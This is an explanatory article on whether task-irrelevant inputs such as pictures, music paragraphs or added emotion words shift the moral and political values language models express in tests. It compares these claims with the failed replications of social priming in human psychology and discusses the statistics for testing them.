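# Whether task-irrelevant inputs shift the values a language model expresses, and how to test it

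## What is being claimed about unrelated inputs and model values

An unpleasant picture, such as a photograph of rubbish, can make a language model more likely to choose the wrong action in an unrelated moral question. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, report this effect in Gemma-3-4B, a small model Google released in 2025. Other researchers have made similar claims about short paragraphs of text and about political opinions.

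Companies and researchers test which values a language model's answers favour, usually by giving it moral dilemmas, political statements or psychology questionnaires and scoring the replies. If an unrelated picture can change the score, a model that does well on such a test may do worse in ordinary use, where questions come with all sorts of other material. There is reason for caution, because similar claims about people, known as social priming, mostly failed when other laboratories repeated the experiments.

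A task-irrelevant input is text or an image that comes before a question and gives no reason to answer it differently. A distractor is a task-irrelevant input that an experimenter picks to see whether answers change.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the sequence so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of research that applies psychological tests to models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe this as a function of the preceding context and the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set by training. The parameters stay fixed during a test, but the context can change. A paragraph about jazz placed before a moral question is as much a part of the context as the question is, and nothing in the calculation marks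 it as irrelevant. Some small effect on the probabilities is therefore unsurprising. The dispute is over whether the effect is large enough to matter and whether it runs in a consistent direction.

Pictures enter the same sequence as the text. Vo (2026) describes the usual method in *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book on vision-language models. A visual encoder cuts the image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), and refines the vectors so that each one also reflects the rest of the picture. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the Gemma 3 models resize a picture to 896 by 896 pixels and condense it into 256 vectors, which the language model treats as "soft tokens". *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in Gemma-3-4B starts with a 64 by 64 grid of patches and pools these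 4,096 into the 256 that join the text. A photograph of rubbish can therefore take up more of the sequence than a short moral question. The newer Gemma 4 12B takes in pixel patches without a separate encoder, as *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) describes, but there too the image and the words are context for the same calculation.

The software usually samples, which means it picks the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce A on one run and B on the next. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

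Testing at temperature zero can mislead because the model then always gives its most probable answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. If an unrelated paragraph lowers the probability of A from 51% to 49%, the printed answer changes from A to B, and a tiny change looks like a reversal. If the paragraph lowers the probability from 99% to 55%, the printed answer stays the same. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. The paper gives the example of a true-or-false test in which the probability of a correct answer varies evenly between one third and one across the questions. The same model scores 67% on average at the normal temperature and 75% at zero.

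### How a forced choice yields a number

Many studies use forced-choice questions. The prompt describes a situation, lists two acts as A and B, and instructs the model to reply with one letter. The simplest score is the share of questions on which the model picks the act that follows a moral rule.

A tester with access to the model's probabilities can use them directly instead of drawing an answer. If the letter for the rule-following act has a probability of 0.60 and the letter for the other act 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over tokens that are not answers, the score for that question is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. The score for the test is the average over all questions. Shaw and colleagues use this method, and Miller recommends it where possible because it removes the randomness of the draw. It does not suit a model that writes out its reasoning first, because the probabilities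 of the letters then depend on the particular reasoning it produced.

In an invented but typical example, a tester gives a model 200 moral choices and samples one answer to each, always listing the rule-following act as A. With no picture, the model picks that act 180 times (90%). When the tester repeats the questions with a photograph of rubbish in front of each, the model picks it 168 times (84%). The reported finding would be that a photograph of rubbish lowers the rate of moral choices by 6 percentage points.

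### What such a score measures

The 90% in the example describes the model's expressed values, meaning what its answers and choices favour on moral, political or similar questions. A score on 200 questions does not establish that the model also holds values, meaning lasting internal priorities that shape its behaviour across situations, including untested ones.

Researchers who measure values in models often define them by the model's output. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) define a value as a consideration that appears to influence a model's response to a subjective question, and they identify values from patterns in the responses. Ye and colleagues use words such as "personality" and "values" for systematic patterns in a model's output, without assuming an underlying psychological state.

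The values a model expresses vary with context even when nothing has gone wrong. Huang and colleagues used language models to label 308,210 real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models and found 3,307 distinct values, many of them tied to particular tasks. For example, "healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately often when people asked for relationship advice. This is desirable, because boundaries are relevant to relationships. The claim at issue is only about shifts caused by added material that should make no difference, as would happen if a photograph of rubbish led a model to choose to leave a hit-and-run victim at the roadside.

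### Standard error, p-value and effect size

The standard error is the usual starting point for judging whether the invented example's fall from 90% to 84% is more than noise. It estimates how much a score would typically differ if the tester drew another set of questions of the same kind. For a score p on n yes-or-no questions, Miller gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.1 percentage points for the 90% and 2.6 for the 84%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 3.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 6-point fall, from just below zero to almost 13 points.

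This calculation treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions. But both conditions used the same 200 questions, and Miller recommends a paired comparison, which takes the difference on each question and calculates the standard error from those differences. That standard error depends on how many answers changed. If 12 answers switched away from the rule-following act and none switched to it, the standard error of the difference is only 1.7 points. If 26 switched away and 14 switched to it, the fall is still 6 points, but the standard error is 3.1 points.

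All of this assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not, for example when a test contains several versions of one scenario. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the input had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The unpaired comparison above gives a p-value of about 0.07. The paired one gives less than 0.001 if 12 answers changed, all in one direction, and about 0.06 if 40 changed, some in each direction. A p-value is not the probability that the photograph has no effect. It also becomes less informative as a researcher makes more comparisons, because among 20 comparisons of inputs that have no effect, one on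 average will fall below 0.05 by chance.

Effect size, meaning how big the difference is, is a separate matter. The simplest measure is percentage points. Psychologists often use Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the individual scores spread. A shift of 0.3 on a six-point scale gives a d of 0.3 if the standard deviation is 1, and a d of 3 if it is 0.1. Interpreting a large d therefore requires knowing which scores the standard deviation was calculated from, which matters for one of the first studies in the field.

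### Where the claim came from

In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) challenge treating a language model as an individual with a settled character. They gave GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, two questionnaires that psychologists developed for people. The first measures ten personal values, such as Tradition, Power and Benevolence. Each item briefly describes a person, and the respondent picks one of six options from "Not like me at all" to "Very much like me". The second measures six cultural values, such as Individualism.

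Before each question, the researchers placed the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article on classical, heavy metal, hip-hop, jazz, reggae or gospel music. The model saw each question separately, without its earlier answers. The researchers ran each questionnaire 50 times with the options shuffled, so that their order would not drive the result, and took the model's most likely answer each time. They compared the six genres with each other.

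The genre had a statistically significant effect on nine of the ten personal values (all except Power) and four of the six cultural values (all except Power Distance and Masculinity). To account for multiple comparisons, the researchers divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of values, which gave 0.005 for the personal values and 0.0083 for the cultural ones. They called this the "unexpected perspective shift effect". Conversations about chess or grammar before the question also shifted the answers, as did presenting the question as computer code. Code is a less clear example of an irrelevant input, because it changes the form of the question itself.

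Kovač and colleagues compared the shifts with changes in people and concluded that the model's were much larger. Between two genres, d reached 2.89, while the largest change they took from the human studies, including one that followed 20-year-olds for eight years, was 0.53. A difference in how d is calculated weakens this comparison. In the human studies, the standard deviation reflects differences between people, whereas for GPT-3.5 it reflects differences between 50 shuffled versions of one questionnaire, answered by one model. The researchers acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect but consider it sound. The paragraphs moved the scores but mostly preserved the model's priorities among the ten values. The researchers measured this by correlating the priorities after one paragraph with those after another, where 1 would mean an identical pattern. The correlations ran from 0.77 to 0.92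 for the music paragraphs, compared with 0.59 for the young adults over eight years.

Whether the paragraphs were irrelevant is also debatable. The d of 2.89 was for Tradition, which scored higher after the paragraph on gospel than after the one on heavy metal. The questionnaire's definition of Tradition includes accepting the customs of one's religion, and gospel is religious music. *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs* (D'Avenia and Basile, 2025), which took this study as its starting point, objects more generally that some genres have ties to particular communities and may carry political associations. It also points out that the study relied on multiple-choice answers alone, whereas most people ask these models open questions.

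The result was for a single model. A follow-up, *Stick to your Role!* (2024), compared how stable different models' expressed values were across conversations on different topics, and found the Mixtral, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and Qwen families more stable than LLaMa-2 and Phi.

### Three explanations of a shift

When a score moves after an unrelated input, there are broadly three possible explanations. The invented example is open to all of them.

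The first is chance, because the tester took one sampled answer per question and some answers would have changed on a second run without the photograph. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, reports that the scores from two runs of a single model can differ by more than the published scores of two rival models. Published error bars may be too narrow to rule out chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

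The second is a fault of the test. The rule-following act was always option A, so the 6-point drop in rule-following is also a 6-point drop in answering A. Perhaps any picture in the prompt makes the model slightly less likely to answer A, whatever that option is. The effect would then be real and repeatable, with a tiny p-value if the tester asked enough questions, but it would have nothing to do with morals. Kovač and colleagues guarded against this by shuffling the options.

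The third explanation is real dependence on context, in which the photograph's unpleasant content makes the model favour the rule-breaking act. If so, the fall should persist when the options are reordered and appear with other unpleasant pictures, but not with dull ones. More than one explanation can be true at once. Of the 6 points, 2 might come from chance, 3 from a bias against the letter A, and 1 from the rubbish in the photograph.

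## How similar claims about people fared when they were repeated

Psychologists have been testing a similar claim about people for thirty years. Priming means showing people a cue, such as a word or a picture, and measuring its effect on what they do next. Social priming is the stronger claim that cues unrelated to the task change people's later judgments or behaviour. The early results for social priming looked at least as convincing as the recent ones for language models.

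### Old age and walking speed

In the best-known experiment, from 1996, Bargh, Chen and Burrows gave 30 students at New York University what they described as a language test. Each item listed five words in scrambled order, and the student had to make a sentence from four of them. Some students got words associated with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo" and "wrinkle", but none that referred to slowness. The others got neutral words. As each student left, a confederate with a hidden stopwatch timed how long they took to walk 9.75 metres along the corridor. Students who had seen the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. The researchers repeated the experiment with 30 new students and got almost the same result, 8.20 seconds against 7.23.

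These are very large effects for a few words in a puzzle. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a post on a blog critical of the field, puts them at d = 1.04 and d = 0.79. Another experiment in the 1996 paper gave 34 students words about rudeness, words about politeness or neutral words, and measured how long they waited before interrupting a conversation. The rudeness group waited 326 seconds on average, compared with 519 for the neutral group. The researchers also questioned 19 other students after the old-age puzzle. Only one had noticed any connection with old age, so the researchers concluded that the words acted without people's awareness.

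Doyen, Klein and colleagues (*Behavioral Priming*, 2012) repeated the walking experiment in Brussels with 120 students, using hidden infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. The students who had seen old-age words took 6.27 seconds and the others took 6.39, a difference well within chance and opposite in direction to the original result.

The researchers then tested whether the experimenters could have produced the original result. They recruited ten experimenters, told half that the words would slow the students down and half that the words would speed them up, and told them which students had seen the words. The sensors showed that the words slowed students only when the experimenter expected it (6.95 seconds for primed students against 6.52 for the others). When experimenters expected faster walking, the sensors showed no real difference, but the experimenters' own stopwatches showed the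 primed students as faster (5.80 seconds against 6.43). Expectations seem to have influenced both the students' behaviour and the measurement.

This second experiment had only 50 students, so its result is fragile too. Doyen and colleagues are also slightly unfair to the original when they write that it reported no precautions to keep the experimenter from knowing which words a student had. The 1996 paper describes packing the tests in advance and picking packets at random. They are still right that a glance at the test is enough to reveal the condition.

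Besides the failed repeat in Brussels, FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one other, by Pashler and colleagues in 2011, which also failed. Doyen and colleagues mention an earlier study that found slower walking, but it did not follow the original method exactly and its timing was just as imprecise.

### Flags and money

Other experiments measured political opinions, so they are closer to the tests on language models. In *A Single Exposure to the American Flag Shifts Support Toward Republicanism* (2011), Carter, Ferguson and Hassin reported that seeing the flag once moved both Republicans and Democrats towards Republican beliefs and voting, with effects up to eight months later. According to an extract in Improbable Research's *Psychology discovery* (2013), the researchers recruited 396 people for an online survey through advertisements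 on social networks.

In another of their experiments, people guessed the time of day in four photographs. One group saw an American flag in two of the photographs, while the other group saw the same photographs without the flag. Everyone then answered eight questions on issues such as abortion and gun control, and the flag group gave more conservative answers. A test of a vision-language model could use almost the same design.

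Caruso, Vohs, Baxter and Waytz reported a comparable effect of money in 2013. People answered a page of questions about themselves with a faint picture in the background, which showed either $100 bills or the same image blurred beyond recognition. Those who saw the bills then expressed more support for the existing social system.

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated both experiments in the first Many Labs project, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014). Research teams in several countries ran one standard procedure on 36 samples, 6,344 people in total, using materials from the original researchers. The effect of the flag was d = 0.03 among the 4,896 people in the American samples, down from 0.50 in the original experiment. The effect of money was −0.02, down from 0.80.

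The original estimates were imprecise and fit anything from a trivial effect to a very large one. Their 95% confidence intervals ran from 0.01 to 0.99 for the flag and from 0.05 to 1.54 for money, as wide as you would expect from about 65 and 30 people. The repeats were much more precise, and the upper ends of their 99% intervals were only 0.10 for the flag and 0.04 for money.

Ten of the eleven other effects in Many Labs replicated consistently, and several of these were effects of context. For example, people who first saw a number that was far too high gave higher estimates of the distance from San Francisco to New York, and this "anchoring" effect was larger than in the original study. Describing a choice in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved changed which option people preferred, and the order of two questions about foreign reporters changed the answers. People's answers therefore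 do depend reliably, and sometimes strongly, on context that bears on the question, whereas the cues that failed were unrelated to it. A test on a language model can include a positive control, meaning a relevant input that ought to change the answer. If the model's answers do not change even then, the test could not have detected an effect of the photograph either.

### Disgust, cleanliness and moral judgment

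Research on disgust is the closest human parallel to showing a model a photograph of rubbish before a moral question. In 2008 Simone Schnall, Jennifer Benton and Sophie Harvey reported that cleanliness makes people judge wrongdoing less severely. In one experiment, 40 people unscrambled sentences, and those whose sentences contained words about cleanliness then gave milder judgments (d = 0.60). In another, 43 people watched a disgusting film clip, and those who washed their hands afterwards gave milder judgments than those who did not (d = 0.85). In 2014 David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan repeated both experiments with the original materials and more people (208 and 126), and found effects within 0.01 of zero in both.

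A year later, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies in which researchers had induced disgust before or during a moral judgment. On average, disgust made judgments slightly harsher (d = 0.11), but the effect disappeared when Landy and Goodwin corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The effect had looked strongest for tastes and smells. In the best-known experiment on taste, which Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz published in 2011, 57 people drank something bitter, sweet or neutral, and the bitter drink led to harsher judgments. In 2020, Eric Ghelfi and colleagues pooled eleven repeats of the experiment, with 1,137 people, and found no reliable effect.

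Disgust has not reliably changed people's moral choices. If an unpleasant picture changes a model's moral choices, researchers should therefore not present that result as a human weakness the model has acquired.

Papers on language models also cite two older studies as precedents, one on smell and one on noise. Philosophers who argue that situations matter more than character cite them too. In 1997 Robert Baron reported that shoppers in a mall were more willing to pick up a pen a stranger had dropped, or to give change for a dollar, where the air smelled of baking or roasting coffee. In 1975 Kenneth Mathews and Lance Canon reported that 80% of passers-by helped a man with his arm in a cast who had dropped some books, but only 15% did when a loud lawnmower was running nearby.

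Neither study is a good precedent. Both measured whether people helped, not how they judged a moral question. The smell of baking was tied to location, and people near a bakery may differ from people elsewhere in the mall. The lawnmower is a doubtful example of an irrelevant cue, because loud noise gives people a reason to hurry past and makes it harder to notice someone in difficulty. The drop from 80% to 15% is too large to be due to chance, even with only about 20 people in each condition. But it came from a single team, and neither study approached the scale of Many Labs.

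### Who ran the repeat

Individual failures to replicate could simply mean that critics happened to pick the weakest findings. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, therefore collected every close replication they could find, meaning those that followed the original method as closely as possible. They found 70, covering 49 original findings. The replications had 434 participants on average, compared with 63 in the originals. Only 12 of the 70 (17%) found a statistically significant effect in the original direction, and the average effect was d = 0.14, compared with 0.72 in the originals.

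All 12 successes came from teams that included an author of the original paper.

| Team running the repeat | Repeats | Significant in the original direction | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Independent | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

If none of the effects existed, chance would produce a significant result in the right direction about 2.5% of the time, or roughly once in 52 attempts. About a quarter of the time, 52 attempts would produce none. The independent results are therefore what one would expect if there were no effects. Their effect sizes also varied no more than random sampling would explain.

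Mac Giolla and colleagues doubt that the original researchers were simply better at running their own experiments, because more than 160 researchers took part in the independent repeats and a skill that all of them lacked would have to be very rare. They suggest selective reporting instead, such as leaving out experiments in which the predicted effect did not appear. Researchers repeating their own work have more reason to do this than outsiders do. The influence of expectations that Doyen and colleagues found in Brussels is another possible explanation. The review also covered 27 preregistered repeats, in which researchers publicly recorded their hypotheses and analysis beforehand. Only one of these succeeded, compared with 11 of the other 43.

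The review searched only one database, and the independent teams covered only 35 of the findings, which they may have chosen because they already doubted them. It also excluded experiments in which each person faced every condition, because papers on them seldom give enough information to calculate comparable effect sizes. The review therefore does not directly show how well experiments with this design replicate, and this is the design normally used to test language models.

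### Word-to-word priming

Semantic priming, in which reading a word speeds up the processing of a related word, has held up much better. For example, people recognise "doctor" faster after reading "nurse" than after reading "cat". The usual explanation is that related concepts are linked in memory, so activating one partly activates the other. A 2009 meta-analysis by Van den Bussche and colleagues, which covered words shown too briefly for people to notice, found an average effect of d = 0.80. It found no significant relation between the size of a study and the size of its effect. Such a relation is a common warning sign that small studies with weak results went unpublished.

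Social priming involves further steps. Words about old age must first bring old age to mind, then bring slowness to mind, and then change how fast someone walks. Evidence for the first step doesn't show that the last one happens. In the Brussels experiment, students who had seen the old-age words picked a picture of an old person more often than chance when the researchers asked them to choose among four pictures, but they walked no more slowly.

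An effect can fail to replicate even when fewer steps separate the input from the judgment. In a classic experiment, Srull and Wyer had people unscramble sentences about hostile acts and then judge an ambiguous stranger. *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)* (2018) describes a repeat in 26 laboratories. People who had read mostly hostile sentences rated the stranger 0.08 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10, but rated a separate set of ambiguously hostile acts 0.08 points less hostile.

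### Hidden moderators

Defenders of social priming argue that failed repeats are weak evidence against it, because the effects are subtle and depend on the setting. Conditions that change the size of an effect, such as the participants' culture or what a symbol means to them, are called moderators. If the original experiment depended on a moderator that nobody has identified, another team could copy every written step and still fail to recreate it.

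This is reasonable in principle, and researchers have tested it in some cases. Before the Many Labs repeat, Carter and colleagues, who ran the flag study, suggested that the effect might depend on how strongly people identify as American, or on whether they think of a typical American as a conservative or a Republican. Klein and colleagues added questions about these conditions and found that each explained less than 0.1% of the variation in answers.

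A more general check is to compare results between sites. Across the 36 samples, the effects of the flag and of money varied no more than chance would predict. Results did not differ between online and laboratory participants, or between samples inside and outside the United States. If the effects depended on an unknown local condition, they should have appeared in some places and not in others. A missing condition could therefore explain the results only if it was missing from every sample.

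The flag researchers have proposed that the effect changed over time, which would fit this pattern. In *Has the Effect of the American Flag on Political Attitudes Declined*, Carter, Pandey and colleagues (2020) combined all the studies from their own laboratories, published and unpublished, with 9,656 participants. They found a conservative shift in the early years, even when they left out the published studies, and a decline after that. The Many Labs teams collected their data in 2013, which may have been too late to find the effect. Including unpublished studies partly addresses the concern about selective reporting. But all the data come from the original laboratories, and the review by Mac Giolla and colleagues gives most reason for caution about such data. Independent teams also can't check the early results by repeating the studies under the conditions of the 2008 election.

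Mac Giolla and colleagues ask the original researchers to state in advance the conditions under which an effect should appear. Until they do, anyone can use the defence to explain away any failed replication.

### The average of 862 effects

The other main defence of priming is statistical. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined 862 effects from 351 studies in which researchers showed people an incidental cue and then measured their behaviour. The average effect was d = 0.37. It was smaller in unpublished reports (0.26) than in published ones (0.39), but still clear. Dai, Yang and colleagues concluded that priming is real and that publication bias alone does not explain the effect.

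Correcting for missing studies lowers the average of 0.37, but how far depends on what one assumes about them. Studies with small samples reported larger effects, and one correction for this reduced the average to 0.29. Another method assumes that journals strongly favour significant results. It gives 0.27 if they favour significant results in either direction, and 0.03, which is not distinguishable from zero, if they favour only those that confirm the prediction. Dai and colleagues consider the first assumption more appropriate because their data include negative effects. With a different method, they still find a significant effect under a severe version of the second assumption. But a priming experiment nearly always has a predicted direction, and a result in the opposite direction would usually be a disappointment, so the second assumption deserves more weight than they give it.

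Only 13 of the 862 effects came from preregistered studies, and these averaged 0.02. Dai and colleagues say 13 effects are too few to be decisive. Most were replications, and they note that replicators also make choices that can produce a failure and that journals may prefer failed replications to successful ones. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) objects that Dai and colleagues treat positive results as evidence while explaining negative ones away, and calls the contrast fatal to their claim. Thirteen effects are too few to justify calling it fatal, but their 95% confidence interval, −0.20 to 0.24, is still hard to reconcile with an average of 0.37.

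None of the 52 independent repeats in the review by Mac Giolla and colleagues succeeded. If the true effect were 0.37, a repeat of typical size, with 126 participants, would detect it a little more than half the time, so more than 20 should have succeeded. The original experiments, with about 60 people each, would have detected it only about 30% of the time. Yet the original researchers reported a significant effect for all 49 findings, which suggests that many unsuccessful attempts went unreported.

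An average can also hide how unpredictable individual effects are. Given the variation Dai and colleagues report, the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 1.1. As Replication Index argues, a positive average across such varied effects does not identify any particular procedure that works reliably. Some of the 862 effects may well be real, but nobody has shown which ones.

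### Where the comparison with language models holds and fails

Despite these results in people, an unrelated picture could still change a language model's answers. Models differ from people, and the text or image before a question always enters a model's calculation. Semantic priming even has a rough counterpart in models, since a paragraph about a hospital should make the word "doctor" more probable. But for the model's moral choices to change, making related words more probable would also have to lead to a different verdict. Effects of that kind failed to replicate in people, and researchers have to demonstrate them separately in models.

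The comparison holds best for the way researchers work. Social priming began with large, surprising effects that small teams found using stimuli they had chosen themselves. The walking effect had a d of about 1 and still failed to replicate, so the d of 2.89 that Kovač and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 does not guarantee replication either. A successful second experiment by the same team is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the 1996 paper that reported the walking effect included one.

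In other respects, testing a model is much easier. Psychologists usually show each cue to a separate group, because people who see both versions may guess the experiment's purpose. Differences between the groups add noise, which only large samples can reduce. A model in a new conversation normally has no record of the previous one, so a tester can ask it all 200 questions from the invented example both with and without the photograph of rubbish. The tester can also repeat the whole test a hundred times at little cost. This removes much of the noise that undermined experiments with 30 students.

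Hidden moderators are also easier to rule out. If a tester publishes the exact prompts, images, model version and settings, another team can repeat the experiment almost perfectly. If the model's parameters are public, the team can do so even years later, which can avoid a dispute like the one over flags in 2008. A model that runs only on its developer's systems can be retested only until the developer changes or withdraws it. The experimenter's expectations also matter less, as long as the model answers with a single letter. They can still affect the results if a person or another model scores longer answers knowing which ones followed the unpleasant picture.

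A hundred runs of one model are more like a hundred answers from one person than like answers from a hundred people. They give a precise estimate for that model, those questions and that photograph, but do not show whether other unpleasant pictures have the same effect or whether other models respond the same way.

Quick testing also makes it easier to find an effect that does not exist. Bargh and colleagues had to bring 30 more students into the laboratory, one at a time, for each new attempt. Someone testing models can try 20 photographs on 5 models and score the answers in 3 ways in an afternoon. If no photograph had any effect, about 15 of those 300 comparisons would still be statistically significant by chance. A paper that reported only the most striking of them could be based on thousands of answers and still be wrong. The number of participants was the obvious thing to check in studies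 of people, but for a claim about models it is more useful to ask how many stimuli, models and analyses the researchers tried, and how they chose which ones to report.

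## Deciding whether the input is really irrelevant

A tester needs to decide whether an input is irrelevant before counting how many answers it changes, because a change made for a good reason is not an error.

One usable test is to imagine a careful judge who has plenty of time, wants to answer the question exactly as asked, and knows what the input is and how it came to be there. The input is irrelevant if the judge could not defend it as a reason to answer differently. For example, a photograph of rubbish is irrelevant to the question of whether to leave a hit-and-run victim at the roadside, because nobody could defend leaving the victim on the grounds that they had just seen the photograph.

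Whether an input is irrelevant depends on the question it is paired with. A photograph might matter to a question about reporting a restaurant to the health inspectors if it could show the restaurant's kitchen. Gospel music is a doubtful choice before a question about religious customs because it could also be relevant.

In the invented example, suppose that 20 of the 200 questions concern litter or hygiene. On these, the model picks the rule-following act 18 times without the photograph and 15 times with it. On the other 180 questions, it picks the rule-following act 162 times without the photograph (90%) and 153 times with it (85%). Leaving out the 20 doubtful questions reduces the drop from 6 percentage points to 5.

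### Emotions added to moral situations

Relevance is harder to judge in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026). Saim and Jiang added a few words about the narrator's feelings to descriptions of moral situations. One, about buying a pedigree dog instead of adopting one from a shelter, then began "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy". They describe the feelings as "not directly tied to the ethical action itself".

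Saim and Jiang mainly used 4,678 situations from Social-Chem-101, a collection of everyday situations and the social norms that apply to them. The situations came from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct, and Saim and Jiang chose ones on which opinion is divided. They also used 1,008 claims about what someone deserves, from the Justice part of the ETHICS benchmark.

For each situation, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 picked one of six positive emotions (compassion, gratitude, joy, love, pride and relief) and one of six negative ones (anger, disgust, embarrassment, fear, remorse and sadness). It wrote a new version of the situation for each emotion, using one of four templates: "Feeling [emotion]", "Out of [emotion]", "In my [emotion]", or an adverb such as "angrily". Seven models, including GPT-5.1, rated the moral acceptability of the original and both new versions on a scale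 from 1 to 7.

| Model | Average shift, positive emotion | Average shift, negative emotion | Order reversed, positive emotion | Order reversed, negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% | 7% |
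| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% | 4% |

The shifts in the table are for the Social-Chem-101 situations. Positive emotions raised the ratings of six models, and negative emotions lowered those of five. The largest shifts, 1.21 and 1.15 points, came from one small model, and the larger models' ratings mostly shifted less.

Saim and Jiang measured reversals on the ETHICS claims, which come in groups of four nearly identical sentences, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. They added the same emotion to all four sentences and checked whether this changed which pair had the higher average rating. The 20% figure is a share of groups, not of individual verdicts. Their formula counts any change of order, including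 ties and cases where the emotion corrected a model's original mistake.

### Whether remorse or joy is morally irrelevant

A careful judge could often defend taking these emotions into account. In one of the experiment's situations, a parent cuts a teenage daughter off from the internet. A parent who does this out of love is probably trying to protect her, while one who does it out of anger may be trying to hurt her. Saim and Jiang told GPT-5.1 not to explain why the narrator felt the emotion. But the template "Out of [emotion]" makes the emotion the motive for the act, and motives are a standard part of moral judgment.

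It is less clear whether "feeling remorse" is irrelevant. The buyer's remorse is irrelevant if the question is only about the act, because it doesn't help the dogs in the shelter. It matters if the question is also about the person, because it suggests that the buyer takes the objection seriously. The rating scale allows both readings, since its top score covers acts that are praiseworthy as well as acceptable, and how much praise someone deserves can depend on their attitude.

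Experiments show that many people treat a person's feelings as morally relevant. In a preregistered experiment, Dyduch-Hazar and Gollwitzer (2024), *Feeling Bad About Feeling Good?*, gave 986 Polish students a story about someone whose partner had betrayed them. The students condemned the character more when the character felt good about taking revenge, and less when the character felt good about not taking it. Both effects were small and they cancelled out, so average condemnation was almost the same for characters who felt good (2.91 on a 7-point scale) and bad (2.96). An average shift near zero can therefore occur even when people take feelings into account.

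Other work separates judgments of the person from decisions about punishment. Halmesvaara, Harjunen and colleagues (2020), in *How bodily expressions of emotion after norm violation influence perceivers’ moral judgments*, showed people photographs of wrongdoers who looked ashamed, sad or neutral. In one experiment, looking ashamed or sad made people think the wrongdoer had a better moral sense and more willing to cooperate with them, but no less willing to punish them. But another experiment found signs that these expressions reduced the wish to punish.

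This shows that people disagree about whether remorse is morally relevant, so an experimenter can't assume that it isn't. It doesn't prove that people are right to take feelings into account.

Saim and Jiang's own explanation of their results also suggests that the emotions were relevant. They found that remorse tended to raise the models' ratings and relief to lower them, which they call paradoxical because remorse is unpleasant and relief is pleasant. They propose that remorse signals that the narrator acknowledges doing wrong, while relief implies that the narrator expected trouble. If so, the models were using the emotions as information about the narrator. The way the emotions were chosen made this more likely, because Saim and Jiang asked GPT-5.1 for a pair that would create a strong moral contrast.

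Whether an emotion is irrelevant to a judgment depends partly on whose emotion it is. Saim and Jiang draw on a psychological theory that people use their own passing feelings as a guide in making judgments. A judge's bad mood is irrelevant to whether someone else acted wrongly, but the emotions in Saim and Jiang's experiment belong to the person being judged. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) comes closer to the theory by steering the judging model itself towards disgust, which mostly made a Qwen3 model's moral condemnation harsher.

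The experiment therefore shows that some models' ratings depend heavily on a narrator's stated feelings. It does not show that irrelevant inputs change expressed values, so the shift of 1.21 points is not comparable with the effect of a photograph of rubbish. A separate criticism is that the models may give the feelings too much weight, since more than a point on a 7-point scale is a lot for one added word.

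### What the comparison with people settles

Saim and Jiang also asked four people to each rate all three versions of 100 Social-Chem-101 situations, which gave 1,200 ratings. The average was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Only one of the four people showed the models' typical pattern, in which positive emotions raise the ratings and negative ones lower them. Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not share the models' systematic shifts, and call this an "alignment gap".

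Four people are too few to support that conclusion. With a negative emotion, their average ratings changed by −0.26, +0.08, +0.31 and +0.85, so the overall rise of 0.25 depends mostly on one person. If the four were a random sample of people, the 95% confidence interval for the average change would be about −0.5 to +1.0, which includes the average shifts of five of the seven models. The comparison is better evidence against the largest shifts, such as Qwen-3-8B's fall of 1.15.

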